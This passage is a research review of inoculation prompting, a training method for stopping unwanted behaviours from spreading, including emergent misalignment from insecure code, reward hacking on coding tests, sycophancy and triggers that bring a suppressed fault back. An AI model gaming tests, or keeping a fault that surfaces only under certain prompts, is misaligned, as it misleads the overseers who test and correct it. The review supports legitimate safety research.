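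An inoculation prompt is an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour shown in the training data. The developer includes it during training and removes it at test time. Tan and colleagues demonstrated the idea with school mathematics problems whose solutions were correct but written in Spanish and in capital letters. After being fine-tuned on these solutions, GPT-4.1 also answered unrelated questions in Spanish and in capital letters.

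The researchers then put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and left the solutions unchanged. When prompted without this instruction, the fine-tuned model almost always answered in English, though often still in capitals. When the training instruction asked for capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

They repeated this with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. After training with the instruction about Spanish, it wrote English in capitals in 35% of its answers under a standard assistant prompt, and in 75% when that prompt also included an instruction to be concise. After training with the instruction about capitals, it wrote ordinary Spanish in 100% and 96% of its answers under the same two prompts. The training data contained no examples of English in capitals or ordinary Spanish.

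Every training example included the instruction, so the models could fit the data without using it as a cue, just as models trained on the documents with warnings could. Yet these models mostly spoke Spanish only when told to.

### Insecure code and other faults

Tan and colleagues used the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training to prevent emergent misalignment. It almost eliminated misaligned answers in GPT-4.1 after fine-tuning on insecure code, and greatly reduced them after fine-tuning on unpopular tastes or on examples of reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly). In the insecure-code experiment, a more specific prompt saying that the model's code often has subtle errors also worked, but a similarly worded prompt that didn't mention errors did not.

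The prompt stopped the fault from spreading to other subjects, but the inoculated models still wrote insecure code without the prompt. Tan and colleagues suggest that this is because the prompt targeted malice in general.

In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested prompts that ask for the exact fault in the data. In their coding experiment, every training solution returned the value that one visible test expected instead of solving the problem. The researchers asked for this in the training prompt, then gave the trained model an ordinary prompt and checked its solutions with two hidden tests. With two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, the model solved more problems than before fine-tuning, even though it had trained only on cheating solutions. They think it learned code syntax and how to follow instructions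 from those solutions without adopting the cheating.

Inoculation also helped in three other experiments:

- A model learned to rate restaurant reviews from data in which every review that mentioned ambiance had a high score. The best inoculation prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to this false pattern.
- A small model learned to check greatest common divisors from conversations in which the user was always right, and so learned to agree with users who were wrong. Most prompts that asserted the user was correct reduced this.
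- A model learned to write persuasive replies from abusive Reddit posts. Four of the five prompts that asked for abuse made its ordinary replies less abusive.

Small changes in wording sometimes made a large difference. In the mathematics experiment, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Prompts that asked for praise made the model praise users less but did not stop it from agreeing with their mistakes.

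### Why asking for the fault might help

Both papers offer roughly the same explanation. Training changes a model to close the gap between its current answers and the answers in the data. If a prompt already makes the model answer in Spanish, the Spanish in the data gives training little to change. Wichers and colleagues express this as a formula, which in words is:

change in ordinary answers = k × (level of the fault in the data − level the prompt elicits before training)

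Here k is the share of a change learned under the training prompt that carries over to ordinary prompts. The formula assumes that training continues until the model matches the data.

Suppose the fault appears in 90% of the training answers and in 5% of the model's ordinary answers before training, and that k is 0.9. If a prompt already elicits the fault 80% of the time, the gap is 10 points, so the rate of the fault in ordinary answers rises by 9 points to 14%. If the prompt elicits it only 20% of the time, the gap is 70 points, and the rate in ordinary answers rises by 63 points to 68%.

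The formula predicts that prompts that elicit more of the fault beforehand will be better at preventing it. Wichers and colleagues measured the correlation between the two across all the prompts they tried. It was 0.90 for restaurant reviews, 0.69 for abusive replies, and 0.57 for both coding and greatest common divisors (an appendix gives 0.60 for coding). The coding figure comes from Mixtral, a model already trained to follow instructions.

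They also estimated k for GPT-4.1 mini by training it on answers with traits such as playfulness and brevity. In 32 combinations of prompt, data and trait, k was close to 1. This suggests that the prompt did little to confine what the model learned, and that inoculation worked by leaving the model less to learn.

Tan and colleagues tested whether a prompt can keep a behavior out of other contexts only if it draws on something the model has already learned. They first taught Qwen to answer in German when the prompt said "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it said "You are Bob". They then trained it on German answers. When this second round used a standard prompt, the model began to answer in German even as Bob, but when it used "You are Alice", the model continued to answer in Spanish as Bob. Without the first round, training with the Alice prompt did not keep German from spreading to other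 prompts.

As in the two-tag experiment, an initially meaningless cue affected later learning because of what the model had learned about it. A similar test with Spanish and capitals had a weaker and less consistent result, so the method doesn't always work with newly learned associations.

Two results don't fit the explanation well. None of the inoculation prompts elicited cheating from the original Qwen 2 base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, yet they reduced cheating after fine-tuning. Likewise, an example of a cheating solution in the prompt elicited no cheating from Mixtral but worked well as an inoculation prompt. Perhaps these models learned to respond to the prompt early in fine-tuning, and it then had its usual effect, but neither paper tests this.

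### When the fault returns

Inoculation may also make a fault depend on the prompt instead of preventing the model from learning it. This would be the equivalent of source-conditioned answering for wrong answers, with the instruction as the cue.

There is good evidence that a prompt asking for the fault keeps it out of other contexts. Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on five sets of harmful advice, always with the prompt about a malicious assistant. The resulting models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with an empty system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt. Some of that 48.1% is obedience to an instruction to be malicious, but harmless prompts can also bring the fault back. Tan and colleagues found that "You write secure code" made models inoculated on insecure code misaligned again.

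The educational control has the same weakness. When Tan and colleagues added "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity" to the prompt, the model trained on educational requests gave some misaligned answers, while the original model gave none. Dubiński and colleagues also found significant misalignment in GPT-4.1 after this training when the test prompts contained cues from the training requests. So the legitimate reason in the training data had not removed the misalignment, although it no longer appeared in answers to the standard questions.

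Kwon and colleagues tried to predict which prompts bring a fault back. They recorded the model's activations just before it began to answer, and measured how similar those for each test prompt were to the average for the training examples. In the 7B model, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with how often misalignment returned, compared with 0.67 for a standard measure of how similar the prompts were in meaning. When the fault was writing in capitals, the correlations were 0.90 and −0.24. A prompt can therefore affect the model's activations much as the training examples do, even if its wording looks unrelated. The correlations don't prove that this similarity causes the fault to return.

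Using a special token in the inoculation prompt has the same problem as using an ordinary sentence. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) teaches a model a new token before fine-tuning and then includes it in the inoculation prompts. On questions like those in training, the misalignment score was 0.21 without a cue and 0.51 with a prompt containing the word "quarantine". Prompts that negated the inoculation prompt often elicited the fault too.

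Models can also learn to confine a fault without an inoculation prompt. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for poisoned fish dishes and the rest for harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when it was asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, as were 8.7% of its replies to a remark about being bored on a fishing trip. Because the harmless recipes contained no fish, the model learned to connect the fault with fish, and it extended that connection to the sea in general.

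Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations had a larger effect. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o was misaligned in 22.3% of answers and GPT-4.1 in 31.2% when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. Without that request, the rates stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. A developer who tested only ordinary questions would have missed nearly all of the misalignment.

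### Losing the wanted behaviour

An inoculation prompt can suppress something the developer wanted the model to learn. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on answers that were both playful and empathetic, with a prompt that asked for playfulness so that the model would learn only empathy. It learned neither trait. According to their formula, a model learns less of any trait the prompt elicits, including a wanted one. Playful answers tend to be empathetic, so a prompt that asks for playfulness tends to elicit empathy too. When the two traits were playfulness and brevity, a prompt that asked for brevity suppressed brevity, and the model still learned almost as much playfulness as it would have without the prompt.

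The method also has trouble with faults that the prompt can't elicit. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on answers in French encoded by a cipher that shifts the first letter of each word by seven places, the second by eight, and so on. They wanted the model to learn to answer in French but not to use the cipher. Before this training, the model couldn't write the cipher when asked, and an inoculation prompt did not stop it from learning to do so. The prompt also failed for hate speech, which the model they tested had learned to refuse.

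Their remedy is to build the fault into the model temporarily. They first train an inoculation adapter, a small set of added parameters, on examples of the fault alone. They then attach it to the model and freeze it while they train a second adapter on the mixed data. The combined model already has the fault, so training pushes the second adapter less strongly to learn it. They discard the first adapter before using the model.

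In the cipher experiment, this produced a model that answered in French without reliably learning the cipher, even though its training data contained no unencoded French words. Adapters also suppressed hate speech, and they partly suppressed agreement with users' mistakes in a model without instruction training. In six set-ups, adapters trained on other subjects worked about as well as adapters trained on the task's own questions.

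Riché and colleagues then looked for prompts that would bring the fault back, using 1,920 answers for each type of prompt. After inoculation prompting, misalignment returned when a prompt negated the training prompt, copied its structure, shared its key words or referred to the subject of the training data. With the basic adapter, they found no new triggers in three set-ups. This makes sense because the fault depends on the removed adapter rather than on words a user might write.

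The basic adapter also weakened the wanted behaviour more than inoculation prompting did. Two variants that adjust the adapter's strength during training kept more of it but were more prone to unexpected triggers, especially the variant that kept the most. Across all nine set-ups, the adapters had the best combinations of suppression and retention, but the margins of error were too wide to tell how large the advantage is.

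A control experiment partly supports both explanations of inoculation. A random adapter had almost no effect. An adapter trained on an unrelated fault somewhat reduced both the wanted and the unwanted behaviour, but much less than the right adapter did. Training in an unusual context therefore seems to account for part of the effect, but eliciting the right fault accounts for more.

### Adding examples without the fault

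In ordinary inoculation, the model never sees a good answer without the request for the fault. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) describes another remedy, stratified inoculation prompting, which adds that contrast. It takes a few training examples that show the wanted behaviour without the fault and gives them varied prompts that don't ask for the fault, including some that negate the inoculation prompt. All the other examples get the inoculation prompt.

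The researchers tested the method on six combinations of wanted and unwanted behaviour, in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Only 5% of the examples were free of the fault, but the researchers repeated these until they made up 25% of training. In every set-up, when prompts didn't ask for the fault, the models showed it less often than models trained with ordinary inoculation. On average, they also kept more of the wanted behaviour, almost as much as models trained only on clean examples.

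Repeating the clean examples explains only part of the improvement. Dymkiewicz and colleagues also tested ordinary inoculation on the same examples with the same repetition, putting the inoculation prompt before every example. This helped, but less than using varied prompts for the clean examples. Training with 5% clean examples, repeated, worked about as well as training with 25 or 50% distinct clean examples without repetition.

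The clean examples have to lack the fault and also show the desired behaviour. When the data combined French with capital letters, clean examples in ordinary French kept the model speaking French. With clean examples that had neither French nor capitals, the model spoke hardly more French than before fine-tuning.

The fault spreads considerably more if examples with the fault end up among the clean ones, but putting clean examples under the inoculation prompt by mistake hardly changes the spread. A developer who can't identify every bad example can therefore be cautious and treat only the clearly clean examples as clean.

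A model trained this way still shows the fault when the prompt asks for it. To reduce this, the researchers replaced some of the faulty answers under the inoculation prompt with clean ones. The fault under that prompt declined roughly in proportion, so replacing half the answers about halved it. They tested this on data built to contain one wanted and one unwanted behaviour, with clean and faulty versions of each answer, whereas real data is likely to contain several faults in varying degrees.

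### Requests and warnings

None of these experiments compares a request for a fault with a warning about a false claim on the same data, so any explanation of why requests seem to work better is an inference. The formula by Wichers and colleagues suggests one explanation. An instruction to speak Spanish makes Spanish answers much more probable before training, so the model has less to learn from them. But a notice that an article is fake does little to help a model predict what the article says. Even if the model knows that a dentist in Portland is invented, it can't guess the dentist's opening hours, so it still has a lot to learn from the text.

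On this view, a new false claim is more like the cipher than like Spanish. The original model can speak Spanish on request, but it can't produce the cipher or the details of an unfamiliar story. An inoculation prompt for a false claim would therefore have to state the claim. Slocum and colleagues' role-play prompt did this, and it kept the claim out of the model's ordinary answers.

A label that forbids a behaviour might even leave the model more to learn, by making the behaviour less likely before training. This would fit Penman's report that such labels made little difference, but Penman's experiment also differs from the inoculation studies in ways other than the label's wording.

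A prompt can sometimes keep a behaviour out of other contexts without asking for it. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on lists of numbers written by a copy that had been told to love owls. This raised the share of answers naming the owl as its favourite animal from about 10% to 25%. A training prompt about hating owls prevented the increase, but one about loving birds did not. The word "owl" seems to have mattered more than the attitude. A warning that names the false claim might work in the same way, but the notices that listed each document's false parts did little against plausible claims.

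The studies also measure different things. Tan and colleagues count it as a success when a model trained on insecure code no longer gives malicious answers about other subjects, even though it still writes insecure code. The document studies test whether the model repeats the planted claim, and by that standard the insecure-code model has learned the fault. The different measures can't explain the whole difference in results, because in the experiments with Spanish and with cheating code, the prompt did suppress the behaviour shown in the training data.

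Someone has to know what a fault is before training to write a prompt that asks for it, which is a drawback for a developer with a large collection of unreliable text. One sentence about malice can cover thousands of examples of insecure code, but thousands of unrelated false claims would probably each need their own prompt.
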